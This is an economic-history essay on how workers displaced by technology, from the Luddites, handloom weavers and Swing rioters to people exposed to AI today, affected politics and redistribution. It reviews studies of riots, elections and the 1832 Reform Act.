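# Job displacement by technology, political backlash and redistribution: the historical record and what it suggests about AI

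## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Technological displacement is the loss of jobs or earnings that follows when a machine or program takes over paid work. People have debated it publicly since at least the 1770s, when machines began to spin cotton in England, and artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened the debate. It raises economic questions about how many people lose work and what they find next, and political questions about how those people react and how governments respond.

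Workers displaced by technology have had very uneven effects on politics. English cotton workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779 and then stopped. Forty years later, the anger of handloom weavers fed a campaign for parliamentary reform that frightened much of the British elite (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*). On the night of 24 April 1907, New York's lamplighters went on strike and left 25,000 gaslights unlit (Carl Benedikt Frey, *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past*, MIT Sloan Management Review). The strike did not save their trade, which was almost 500 years old and soon disappeared. Most displaced groups have gone more quietly. The question is why a few of them alarmed governments, and whether workers displaced by AI would be likely to do the same.

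### How a machine can raise output and lower wages

The English economist David Ricardo believed in 1817 that labour-saving machinery benefited every class. By 1821 he had changed his mind, and he added a chapter explaining why to the third edition of his main book, *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In one example from that chapter, a farmer who employs a hundred men finds that the food of fifty of them would yield more if he fed it to horses. Ricardo gave no harvest figures, so the ones here are illustrative.

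The farm grows 1,000 bushels of grain with a hundred men. Each man earns 8 bushels and the farmer keeps 200. With fifty men and the horses, it grows 1,100. The horses eat 400, the remaining men earn 400, and the farmer keeps 300, leaving aside the price of the horses. Output has risen by a tenth and the farmer's income by half, but fifty men earn nothing. They offer to work for less, and the wage drops to 6 bushels. The farmer then keeps 400, and the men who kept their jobs earn less than before.

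Pay went down even though average output per man more than doubled, from 10 bushels to 22. An employer deciding whether to hire considers how much one more worker would add, which economists call the marginal productivity of labour, and with horses in the field a fifty-first man adds little. As Acemoglu and Johnson point out, economic theory doesn't guarantee that average and marginal productivity move together, and automation tends to widen the gap between them.

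What happens to the fifty depends on the rest of the economy. Reabsorption is their movement into other paid work, and it matters how soon they find that work and what it pays. Ricardo thought that manufacturers or households might hire them if the harvest grew enough, and that the farmer's extra savings would in time pay for new employment. Acemoglu and Johnson add two conditions. New technology has to create new tasks for people as well as remove old ones, which in their account did not happen widely in Britain until after about 1850. Workers also need enough bargaining power, through unions or votes, to claim a share.

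Ricardo did not want the state to discourage machines. He argued that this would drive capital abroad and eliminate all the jobs it supported, while machines would eliminate only some of them. But he insisted that workers' hostility to machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error".

### Displacement, recessions and exposure

The United States has surveyed displaced workers every two years since 1984. The survey covers people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their plant closed or moved, there was too little work, or their employer abolished the position. Mergers and import competition can also cause such losses, and the published data do not separate out those caused by technology. The survey is still the best available source on reabsorption. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), 3.3 million people lost jobs they had held for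 three years or more between 2023 and 2025. In January 2026, 66.1 percent of them were employed again, 18.3 percent were unemployed and 15.7 percent had left the labour force. Among those who had gone from one full-time job to another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent two years earlier.

Unemployment in an ordinary recession differs from displacement by technology. In a recession, employers lay people off because customers have stopped buying, and many of the jobs return when the customers do, whereas a job taken over by a machine does not. Both can happen at once. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow American men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. The present value of the men's lost lifetime earnings (future losses discounted to today's money) equaled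 1.4 years of their old earnings if national unemployment was below 6 percent when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. A machine introduced in a slump may therefore do far more harm than the same machine introduced in a boom, and it is harder to tell whether people are angry about the machine or the slump.

Exposure is an estimate of how far a technology could affect an occupation, firm or place. The best-known figures for AI date from 2023: 80 percent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to language models, and 19 percent had half or more. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a task counted as exposed if a tool built on such a model could at least halve the time it took, with no loss of quality. This procedure did not record what employers did. The scores can also depend on which model assigns them. The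 paper cites a replication in which three newer models applied the same rubric and produced average exposures that differed 3.6-fold. *AI and jobs* (2025) notes that even a correct score does not show whether an occupation will vanish, change, or require its workers to retrain.

Greater exposure to AI does not always mean fewer jobs. The November 2026 version of *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, by Dominski, Boes and Lee, tracked American occupations from early 2023 to mid-2026 and found that total employment did not fall in those whose exposure rose most. But these occupations employed fewer people under 30: each standard deviation of added exposure went with a drop of roughly 8 percent. Unemployment did not rise among young people who had worked in them, which suggests that employers hired fewer beginners rather than laying more people off. The paper does not claim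 to prove that AI is the cause. If it is, the loss is politically awkward, because people who were never hired do not appear in the survey of displaced workers and have no former workmates to organise with.

### Four political outcomes

Writers on automation often warn of "instability" as though it were one thing. It helps to keep four outcomes apart:

- Unrest: riots, machine-breaking, disruptive strikes and mass demonstrations.
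- Electoral change: votes moving to other parties or candidates.
- Redistribution: taxes, transfers, public services or shared ownership that move income or wealth towards those who have less.
- Regime change: new rules about who governs, which may mean a wider right to vote or the end of a democracy.

Any of these can happen without the rest. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, clearly driven by the weavers' distress, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. Parliament was not reformed until 1832, in the wake of the Swing riots among farm labourers. The reform widened the franchise, and two years later the reformed Parliament made poor relief harsher. In the United States, Congress began to pay for retraining in 1962 without machine-breaking to prompt it. Commentators of that period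 mostly regarded the harm to workers as a problem to be managed, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety*. Votes can also shift without unrest. Frey and two co-authors found that in 2016 Donald Trump made his largest gains over the previous Republican candidate in communities where robots had affected manufacturing more.

Backlash is organised or electoral action against a technology, its owners or the government that people hold responsible. The definition includes owners because English textile workers of the 1810s resented the factory owners' hold on the gains more than the machinery, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *When the Luddites Fought Back*. Anxiety in opinion polls does not count as backlash. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey cited in Frey's MIT Sloan Management Review article, 85 percent of American respondents favoured restricting robots to hazardous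 work, but Congress passed no such restriction.

Some scholars expect the outcomes to reinforce one another. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, argue that inequality from AI would increase both elite influence and public discontent, that both would weaken democracy, and that a weakened democracy would be less able to redistribute. Large-scale displacement could speed up this cycle. The argument is coherent, and it implies that democracy could decline without any riots. But each link is a separate claim, and evidence that displaced workers change their votes supports only one of them.

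### What history can and cannot prove

The historical record of job displacement has a selection problem. Riots lead to trials, troop movements and newspaper reports, and later attract historians, while a trade that shrinks as its members retire leaves few records. The famous cases therefore overstate how often displacement ended in violence, because violence is what made them famous. A proper comparison would include all the groups that machines displaced, even those nobody wrote about, but no complete list of them exists.

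Histories of displacement also seldom include cases where resistance succeeded early, because the machine never spread and there was no displacement to study. Frey mentions a steam cotton mill company in Shanghai in 1876, which craft guilds opposed so fiercely that local officials refused to support it. In 1523 King Sigismund of Poland forbade craftsmen to devise or use new inventions. These cases are among the clearest examples of threatened workers, or rulers afraid of unrest, getting their way. The familiar episodes therefore probably make violence seem a more common result of displacement than it is, and may also make successful opposition seem too rare.

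It is also hard to separate the effects of technology from those of other events. In the decades when power looms spread, the Napoleonic Wars disturbed grain prices, the weather was bad and Britain's population grew at an unprecedented rate. Ricardo observed that the end of a war lowers wages by itself, because discharged soldiers and sailors compete for work. Researchers studying AI have the same difficulty. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, just as the American technology industry began to contract, amid high inflation and the sharpest rise in interest rates in decades.

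Medical researchers deal with this by assigning treatments at random, but nobody can randomly assign power looms or unemployment to towns. Economists instead look for a natural experiment, which Science News' *Methods of getting results from real-world experiments win 2021 economics Nobel* (2021) describes as a naturally occurring difference between groups that do and do not experience some condition. For example, American cities switched to automatic telephone exchanges in different years, and Feigenbaum and Gross used that timing in *Answering the Call of Automation* to see what happened to young women's work. The comparison is sound as long as young women's work was not already changing differently in the cities that switched early. One check is a placebo test, which runs the same comparison on years before the technology arrived. If a gap also appears in those years, the technology did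 not cause that gap. Dominski and colleagues ran such a test on 2017 to 2022 and found no similar decline among the young.

Often there is no such convenient timing. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether robots change votes. The factories that buy robots may be in towns that were already losing orders, and the lost orders could change votes on their own. One way round this is to use an instrumental variable, an outside factor that affects how many robots a town gets and affects its votes in no other way. A common choice is the pace at which the same industries adopted robots in other countries, since that mostly reflects what robots can do rather than one town's troubles. The researcher then uses only the part of local adoption that the outside factor predicts. Say that towns where the factor is high have two more robots per thousand workers than towns where it is low, and swing one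 percentage point further towards some party. The estimated effect is half a percentage point for each extra robot per thousand workers.

The calculation is easy, but no test can fully establish the assumption behind it, that foreign robot purchases are linked to American votes only through robot adoption in America. A worldwide slump in car sales, for example, might affect both foreign factories' robot purchases and the mood of voters in Michigan.

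Both methods have a limit that matters a good deal for AI. They compare places or occupations that a technology affected more with others that it affected less, so they can't measure any effect that is the same for all of them. A study can show that robots changed votes in Michigan relative to Wyoming without measuring their effect on American politics as a whole.

### Why AI may differ from earlier machines

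AI may affect a great many occupations at once. UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) reports on a study by the UN's labour agency and a Polish research institute, which estimated that one in four jobs worldwide is potentially exposed to generative AI. The study predicted that most of these jobs would change rather than disappear.

AI may also be spreading faster than the power loom did. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833, so weavers saw them spread over twenty years. Dominski and colleagues date the spread of chatbots at work to March 2023, of models that reason step by step to January 2025, and of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, to January 2026. The two measures are not quite comparable, because these dates mark when use took off, while the loom figures count machines in place, and firms can take years to reorganise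 around a tool they already have.

AI also affects educated work. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) suggests that it may affect nonroutine jobs in particular, but shows that forecasts of which occupations are vulnerable differ widely. Frey attributes the failure of the Luddites, the English machine-breakers of the 1810s, to their lack of political clout. Accountants and lawyers have votes, savings and professional bodies. They might be much harder to ignore, or their savings might allow them to wait and see.

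Of these differences, breadth seems to matter most for reabsorption. The spinners' riots died out after 1779 largely because cheap machine-made yarn created a boom in handloom weaving, which was easy to learn and which no machine could yet do well. When power looms began to replace the weavers, spinning had already moved into factories and no other trade nearby was growing fast enough to employ them.

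## Luddites and handloom weavers in Britain, 1811 to the 1840s

The most famous revolt of the period began among knitters, who were far outnumbered by handloom weavers. In February 1811 men around Nottingham, Leicester and Derby started smashing the frames that made stockings and lace. They signed their threatening letters with the name of Ned Ludd, an apprentice who, according to legend, had once smashed his master's frame with a hammer. By the spring of 1812 workers in Yorkshire and Lancashire had adopted the name in their own disputes.

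### What the Luddites wanted

The framework knitters of the East Midlands objected to wage cuts and to "cut-ups", cheap stockings that employers cut from wide pieces of knitted fabric and sewed together. They had no objection to the stocking frame, a hand-powered machine that their trade had used for generations.

The machines themselves threatened the croppers of Yorkshire, highly skilled men who finished woollen cloth by trimming its raised surface with hand shears. Gig mills and shearing frames could do the same work with much less labour, and in 1809 Parliament had repealed the last of the old laws protecting workers in the woollen trade.

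Weavers in Lancashire attacked factories that used steam-powered looms, although such looms were still rare. *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (Horn 2005) reports that thousands of people joined the Yorkshire and Lancashire attacks, and that many of them did work that no machine yet threatened. Food was expensive and trade was poor in 1812, so not everyone who joined the attacks necessarily opposed machinery.

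Breaking machines also made sense as a way to bargain. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 had outlawed unions, and strikes were also difficult to organise because knitters worked in scattered cottages and had no strike funds. Employers could replace knitters who stopped work, but nobody could work a broken frame. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called the method "collective bargaining by riot" and showed that weavers and miners had used it for a century. He cited a letter of 1814 from the town clerk of Nottingham about a strike against one hosiery firm. Most of that firm's knitters owned their frames, so they could hurt it just by stopping work. Other firms controlled their knitters by renting frames to them, and the clerk thought that destroying the frames was perhaps the most effective way to coerce those employers.

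### Troops, hangings and small victories

In the first year the Midlands Luddites made at least a hundred attacks and destroyed about 1,000 frames, or 4 percent of the 25,000 in the area. The destroyed frames were worth between £6,000 and £10,000 in total. Horn puts the damage from the first outbreaks in all three regions at perhaps £100,000.

The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808 to fight Napoleon's armies. Early in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and Lord Byron was one of the few who objected. When a crowd attacked a steam-loom factory at Middleton that April, the defenders killed five people and wounded eighteen. The historian Smith writes in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd* that the authorities at York hanged seventeen men within a week in January 1813 for an attack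 on a mill and the murder of a manufacturer. Across the country, the authorities hanged more than thirty Luddites in 1812 and 1813. Despite the death penalty, knitters broke several hundred more frames between the winter of 1812 and early 1817.

The Luddites won higher wages and a halt to cut-ups in Nottingham, and a stop to shearing frames in Yorkshire in 1812, according to Horn, but none of these gains lasted. Shearmen in Wiltshire, who had rioted between 1799 and 1802, kept gig mills out of their district until after 1815. That was a good part of a working life, but the district was losing the woollen trade to Yorkshire in the meantime. Hobsbawm cautions that many small employers also disliked the new machines, and that nobody can say how much of the delay in such cases was due to them.

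### The long decline of the handloom weavers

The weavers' decline took half a century. Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce the best available estimates of employment in the cotton industry:

| Year | Handloom weavers | Cotton factory workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 |
| 1801 | 164,000 | 83,000 |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 107,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 |
| 1839 | 135,000 | 259,000 |
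| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 |

Handloom weavers' wages collapsed long before their jobs disappeared. A weaver earned about 240 old pence (£1) a week in 1806, 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Factory workers earned about 120 pence in both 1806 and 1820. An 1835 parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds by the early 1820s, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

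The dates only partly fit Acemoglu and Johnson's account, which connects this collapse with the power loom. By 1820 the handloom weavers had already lost more than half their pay, yet only 11,000 people wove cotton in factories, compared with 240,000 at home. Pay fell partly because anyone could learn to weave. *The Industrial Revolution* recounts that during the boom of the late eighteenth century, farmers had to raise wages to keep their labourers from leaving to weave. Another 56,000 people joined the trade between 1806 and 1820, even as pay fell. Overcrowding and the disruption of war probably caused much of the early decline, and the power loom then prevented any recovery. By the mid-1820s it was up to seven and a half times as fast as a handloom.

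Weavers stayed in the trade partly because there was little other work nearby and partly because they valued their independence. Power-loom mills also preferred to hire women and children, whom they could pay less. In 1825, most weavers were therefore still working, but for longer hours and a fraction of their old income, so an unemployment count, had there been one, would have missed most of this displacement.

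The weavers' main demand was a legal minimum wage. The House of Commons rejected a bill for one in 1808, and in 1835 it rejected another plan to regulate weavers' pay, despite the evidence of poverty its own committee had gathered. Witnesses who want help have a motive to exaggerate, but Acemoglu and Johnson note that observers with no sympathy for the weavers described the same poverty. As Parliament kept refusing, more weavers concluded that it had to be reformed. They were prominent in the reform campaign of 1818 and 1819, but the Reform Act of 1832 left nearly all of them without a vote.

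Many then joined Chartism, a mass movement named after the People's Charter of 1838, which called for the vote for every adult man, a secret ballot and four other changes to elections. Handloom weavers were among its most committed supporters in the northern textile districts. The Commons rejected the Chartists' petitions in 1839 and 1842, although the second had more than three million signatures, and the movement faded after a third failed in 1848. By 1839 cotton factories employed almost twice as many people as handloom weaving did. The weavers were still numerous and aggrieved, but a strike by them would no longer have cost manufacturers much.

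### Engels' pause

According to Allen (2009), *Engels' pause*, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent. From 1840 to 1900, the real wage grew faster than output per worker, by 123 percent compared with 90 percent. Robert Allen, an economic historian, named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, later Karl Marx's co-author, who described the misery of English workers in an 1845 book.

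Allen explains both phases with one model. The new inventions required a great deal of capital, which came mainly from property owners' savings and took decades to accumulate. The scarcity of capital raised the rate of profit from about 10 percent a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent by the middle of the nineteenth. Those profits paid for more investment, and once the stock of capital had caught up with the technology, wages grew along with output.

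Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, disputes both the size of the gap and its meaning. Using Allen's method, he recalculates the rise in output per worker as 39 percent, and he notes that Allen's own cost-of-living index would put the rise in wages at 18 percent. On these figures, output per worker still grows about twice as fast as wages, but the gap is smaller.

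Crafts's second objection concerns who received the gains. Labour's share of national income is wL/pY, where w is the money wage, L the number of workers, Y the amount Britain produced and p the price of that output. The real wage depends instead on the price of what workers bought. These prices diverged because cotton cloth, much of it for export, became far cheaper. With the correct p, Crafts finds that labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 60.2 percent in 1860, whereas Allen had it falling to 44.4 percent. The share going to profits also rose, but at the expense of landowners.

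Other historians think that wages themselves rose faster. Gregory Clark's figures show a gain of 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840, which would mean there was no pause. Much of this dispute is about the price of bread, which Clark inferred from the price of wheat, while Allen used records of what bakers charged for a standard loaf. Allen's method seems safer, and Acemoglu and Johnson also prefer it.

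On balance, living standards probably did lag, but it is doubtful that owners took their gains out of labour's share. Either way, the weavers were ruined, as their real wages fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820 on either price index. A national average can hold steady or rise while a quarter of a million people fall into poverty.

### Rulers, manufacturers and the comparison with France

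Carl Benedikt Frey argues that the decisive change was the government's support for machines. Earlier rulers had often blocked them because they feared unrest and gained little from the new methods. By the time of the Luddites, Britain's rulers defended machines because they profited from trade and manufacturing and needed both to compete with other states.

British history supports this well. Hobsbawm writes that when weavers in the west of England rioted in 1726 and 1727, ministers regretted the arrests and helped the men to petition, and Parliament approved a collective agreement that gave them most of what they wanted. By 1814 Parliament had repealed the old apprenticeship laws and ended magistrates' power to set wages. Between 1793 and 1820 it passed more than sixty acts against collective action by workers.

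France complicates this argument. The French government was also promoting English-style machinery in the 1780s. On 14 July 1789, the day the Bastille fell, a crowd of woollen workers wrecked spinning machines in Rouen, and by October rioters in the area had destroyed more than 700. In Troyes a crowd murdered the mayor, who had been accused on placards of favouring machines. The next day the city's leaders banned mechanised spinning, even though the ban would put at least 800 people out of work. Officials in Amiens later endorsed limits on the number of machines. Horn argues that fear of a "threat from below" made French manufacturers and officials cautious for a decade, and that this helps to explain why France fell a generation behind. Saylor Academy's essay *Machine-Breaking in England and France* concludes that French crowds "largely got what they wanted".

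That conclusion is probably too strong. The authorities in Rouen hanged six rioters, so they were hardly passive, and revolution and war would have discouraged investment even without machine-breaking. Earlier historians of French industry doubted that workers' hostility was a serious obstacle. Some of Horn's best evidence is a petition from manufacturers in Troyes, who said they had stopped buying machines because rioters attacked them. But they were asking for public money, which gave them a reason to stress the danger.

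Even so, the comparison suggests amending Frey's account to include a government's power to protect machines as well as its support for them. Both governments wanted machines, but only the British one could reliably protect them. Support and power together explain the defeat of the Luddites fairly well. They explain less about the handloom weavers, whom the market impoverished with little use of military force. The government contributed to the weavers' poverty by refusing a minimum wage.

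### Whether an AI backlash must fail

*History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, argues from such cases that opposition to AI should prove "noisy, full of drama and ultimately fruitless". Active Luddites never numbered more than a few thousand, in a country with perhaps a million textile workers. The article argues that most people ignored the losers' protests because they stood to gain from cheaper cloth. It concedes that AI threatens lawyers, doctors and other professionals who have far more influence than the croppers had, and that AI could cause longer and more severe disruption.

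The account of public opinion in 1812 is weak. Hobsbawm found widespread sympathy for machine-breakers, and nobody in Nottinghamshire informed on a single Luddite, though many small employers must have known who they were. Large majorities in Parliament supported the crackdown, but fewer than one man in ten could vote. Most workers had also benefited little by then, if Allen is even roughly right about wages. The Luddites' defeat is therefore little evidence of what an electorate would do today.

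By the article's standard, a movement also succeeds only if it blocks a technology entirely and permanently, which few have done. The Midlands Luddites were not attempting this, since they wanted better pay and an end to shoddy goods. Workers who object to AI may similarly want a share of the gains or slower adoption. In Wiltshire and Troyes, the threat of disorder at least delayed new machinery.

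It is equally hard to credit the Luddites with workers' later gains. Smith sees their solidarity as leading to trade unions, Chartism and the wider franchise of 1832 and 1867. Some habits and memories surely carried over, but given the dates, other causes must explain a great deal. Parliament legalised unions in 1824, seven years after the last raids, partly because reformers persuaded it that the ban itself was provoking conflict. Wages began to rise steadily only around 1840, which Allen attributes to investment, not protest. Almost no handloom weavers were left by 1867, when the Reform Act gave many urban working men the vote.

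## The Swing riots and the Reform Act of 1832

The handloom weavers waited in vain for Parliament to help them. Farm labourers in southern and eastern England were even less politically organised, but their riots in 1830 came as a long dispute over parliamentary reform was reaching a crisis, and probably helped the reformers win. The labourers themselves did not get the vote. The riots are named after Captain Swing, an invented leader whose signature appeared on threatening letters to farmers, landowners and parsons.

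### Threshing machines and winter work

Labourers threshed grain by hand, beating it with a wooden flail to loosen it from its husks. They did this in barns through the winter, when there was little other farm work. Caprettini and Voth report in *Rage against the Machines* (2020) that threshing provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. In one parish near Canterbury that had no threshing machines, a landowner estimated that the work kept at least fifteen men employed until May.

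Andrew Meikle invented the first threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and unreliable, and farmers bought them in larger numbers only after 1810. A horse-powered machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-powered one about tenfold. The machines created no skilled jobs, since women and boys could operate them. Caprettini and Voth give winter unemployment as 7.6 percent where machines had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere. The winter average in their data is 12.8 percent, so these two figures probably measure the rise in unemployment from summer to winter.

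Machines had been spreading for twenty years by 1830, so they alone cannot explain why the riots began when they did. The harvests of 1828 and 1829 were poor, and the spring and summer of 1830 were unusually wet. Irish migrants were competing for farm work. In many places, enclosure had already turned common land into private fields, so labourers had lost the grazing for a cow or a few sheep and were left dependent on wages.

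The first disturbances broke out at Sevenoaks in Kent on 3 August 1830, and at the end of the month labourers near Canterbury destroyed a threshing machine. The riots spread along the roads and peaked in November. Typically a farmer received a letter from "Swing" demanding higher wages and the removal of machines. If he ignored it, a crowd of 200 to 400 people might arrive at the farm. Other rioters set fire to hayricks at night. Between 1830 and 1832 there were more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, and rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. They targeted property, and the only recorded death was a rioter's. Troops eventually restored order. The authorities carried out 19 of the 252 death sentences passed by the courts and transported nearly 500 people to Australia.

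### Comparing parishes with and without machines

Nobody had counted threshing machines at the time, so Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, published between January 1800 and July 1830, for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements, either for farms that came with a machine or from manufacturers who listed their customers. They took further locations from a series of official farm surveys. They compared where the machines were with where the riots happened across 9,674 parishes, the small districts that ran local affairs in England and Wales.

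Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of the parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6 percent of those without one. Denser parishes and those closer to the first riots had more unrest anyway, so Caprettini and Voth ran regressions that allow for such differences. Each extra machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, a large difference given that the average parish had 0.31. But machines and the other measured characteristics together explain only about 6 percent of the variation in riots between parishes.

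This comparison could understate or overstate the effect of machines on rioting. Farmers who feared a riot may have decided against a machine, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. It would look larger if something else about a parish both attracted machines and provoked riots, which may also have happened.

Caprettini and Voth therefore used an instrumental variable, the share of heavy clay soil in each parish. Wheat was the only crop that early machines could thresh at a profit, and British farmers preferred to sow it on lighter soils, which were easier to work. Clay thus made farmers less likely to buy a machine, and the soil long predated the machines. A parish entirely on clay had 0.033 fewer recorded machines and 0.214 fewer riots than a similar parish with no clay. If clay reduced riots only by keeping machines out, then 0.033 machines account for 0.214 riots, or about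 6.5 riots per machine. The two published estimates are 6.4 and 6.6.

The condition in that last step may not hold. Clay parishes resembled the others in population density, occupations and the share of land under cereals, and they had seen no less unrest before 1830. But Caprettini and Voth found only 679 cases of arson or machine-breaking between 1758 and 1829, so the comparison of earlier unrest is a weak test. Parishes that grew wheat may also have suffered more from the bad harvests of the late 1820s, whether or not their farmers had bought machines.

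### Why the soil estimate is so high

The soil estimate is more than sixteen times the ordinary one. Machines missing from the data probably explain most of the difference. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those (11 percent) had ever advertised one. Caprettini and Voth cite this as a reason to think the ordinary estimate is too low. The missing machines also make the soil estimate too high. Suppose, for illustration, that each machine really causes 0.7 riots and that the newspapers mention one machine in ten.

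| | 1,000 light-soil parishes | 1,000 clay parishes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real machines | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Recorded machines | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Riots caused by machines | 210 | 70 | 140 |

Dividing 140 riots by the 200 real machines gives the correct figure of 0.7 riots per machine. A researcher who knows about only the 20 recorded machines would get 7.

The ordinary comparison is affected much less. If no parish has more than one machine, the 40 parishes with a recorded machine each have one, and 360 of the other 1,960 have one that went unrecorded. The first group still has about 0.57 more riots per parish than the second, which is not far below the true figure.

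If the sources captured 11 percent of machines everywhere, the published soil estimate falls to roughly 0.7 riots per actual machine. That is about twice the ordinary estimate and much easier to believe.

Undercounting of machines does not explain why the estimate implies more riots than took place. The 9,674 parishes had about 600 recorded machines and just under 3,000 riots. At 6.4 riots per recorded machine, the machines would have caused about 3,800 riots. Assuming more machines with a smaller effect each leaves this total unchanged. The margin of error is wide, and its lower end, about 3.2 riots per recorded machine, would attribute a little under two-thirds of the riots to machines. Soil may also have influenced unrest in ways unrelated to threshing. Machines were very probably a substantial cause of the riots, but the evidence does not support a precise share.

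### Other work and common land

Caprettini and Voth also found that the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to one of 15 manufacturing centres as in the farther half. They suggest that labourers there could leave for the towns instead of fighting for their old work, which the economist Albert Hirschman would call choosing "exit" over "voice". The link was also weaker where landowners had enclosed less of the common land, so more labourers could still keep animals.

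Both results fit the idea that people riot less when they have another job to go to or some other income. Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive, because the soil instrument is too weak when they split the sample of parishes in half, so they relied on ordinary regressions. Enclosure alone did not produce riots. The heavily enclosed Midlands stayed mostly quiet, perhaps because potteries, coal mines and ironworks were expanding nearby.

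### The election of 1831

When the riots began, at most 3 percent of the English population could vote. Many members of Parliament (MPs) sat for small market towns, some of them almost deserted, where a landowner in effect chose the MP. Manchester, Birmingham and Leeds had no MPs of their own. The Tories, who opposed reform, had governed for most of the previous 25 years, but their government fell in November 1830, at the height of the unrest. Earl Grey, leader of the more reform-minded Whigs, formed the next government and told the House of Lords that he meant to act on the principle "of reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow".

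On 22 March 1831 the House of Commons approved Grey's reform bill by 302 votes to 301. The majority was too narrow to get the bill through its later stages intact, so Grey asked the king to dissolve Parliament. The Whigs comfortably won the election held between April and June, which was in effect a referendum on the bill. The Lords still rejected the bill that autumn. It became law in June 1832, after unrest in the industrial towns and after the king promised to create new lords if Grey needed their votes.

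The Swing riots peaked between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, so it is possible to test whether they changed the result. In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) counted the riots within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies and found an average of 9.5. They then examined the share of seats won by the Whigs and their few Radical allies, controlling for how each constituency had voted in 1826 and for its economy and electoral rules. That share rose 13.7 percentage points, from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831.

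Aidt and Franck estimated the effect of the riots in three ways. One was an ordinary regression, in which each nearby riot was associated with an extra 0.47 percentage points for the Whigs. They write that this explains "about half" of the swing, but their own figures put it lower. They calculate that the riots raised the Whig share to 48.1 percent, an increase that accounts for 38 percent of the swing. Multiplying 0.47 by the average of 9.5 riots gives 4.5 points, or a third of the swing.

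They also matched constituencies that had seen more than one riot with similar ones that had seen one or none. The Whigs did about 14 points better in places with more riots, enough to account for roughly three-quarters of the national swing.

The third estimate uses travel time from Sevenoaks as an instrument for the number of riots. The riots spread along the roads from there, so constituencies many days' walk away tended to have fewer. Aidt and Franck measured the distances on a digitised road map of the early 1830s, assuming a walking pace of 30 km a day. Each extra day's walk went with about one riot fewer and 2.6 points less for the Whigs, or 2.5 points per riot. With 9.5 riots, the effect would be 24 points, far more than the whole swing. It seems likelier that distance from Sevenoaks also reflects other regional differences in politics than that the Whigs would have lost ground heavily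 without the riots. The instrument loses most of its power to predict riots once the calculation includes latitude and longitude.

Other checks are more reassuring. The riots do not predict the 1830 election result, which was decided before they peaked, and riots 50 to 75 km away made no detectable difference in 1831. Both findings are what we would expect if voters were reacting to violence they had seen themselves. The riots therefore seem likely to have had some effect. Aidt and Franck go further and conclude that the Whigs would not have won a majority without the riots, but this depends on their larger estimates. On the smallest, the Whigs would still have taken about 52 percent of English seats.

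To explain why fires and broken machines would make property owners more willing to share power, Aidt and Franck draw on the theory that elites extend the vote to prevent a revolution. In their account, voters feared that the rioters might join forces with urban radicals, and hoped that a limited reform would satisfy the middle-class critics who might otherwise lead the alliance. Revolutions in France and Belgium in 1830 made the danger easier to imagine. The election results are consistent with this motive but cannot confirm it, because some voters may simply have approved of how the Whig government had put down the riots. Aidt and Franck tested this alternative and found mixed evidence. The Whigs did better in counties where the courts had imposed more harsh sentences, but worse in those where a special commission had tried the rioters.

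### The vote in the House of Commons

The bill reached the voters in this form only because it survived a Commons vote in March 1831. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), Aidt and Franck examined how 466 English MPs voted that night. They used a database of protests, compiled from London newspapers and other periodicals, to estimate how many people in each MP's county had joined violent or peaceful protests since 1828. They also counted the petitions for and against reform from each constituency.

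Rural violence, which consisted of the Swing riots, had no detectable influence on how MPs voted, but urban violence had some. An MP was 24 percentage points more likely to support the bill for every additional 10,000 people who had taken part in urban violence in his county, and 2.5 points more likely for every additional 10,000 who had taken part in peaceful meetings and demonstrations about reform. However, when Aidt and Franck included both kinds of violence, peaceful meetings and demonstrations, and petitions in a single calculation, only the petitions and the peaceful meetings and demonstrations remained statistically significant.

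Aidt and Franck estimate that exposing every MP to a fairly high level of urban violence instead of a fairly low one would have gained the bill between eight and eleven votes. The same change in petitions would have gained it about ten, and in reform meetings about three. Self-interest also mattered. MPs for county seats, which the bill would increase from 80 to 144, were 27 percentage points more likely to support it. The majority was one vote, so any of these influences could have decided the outcome.

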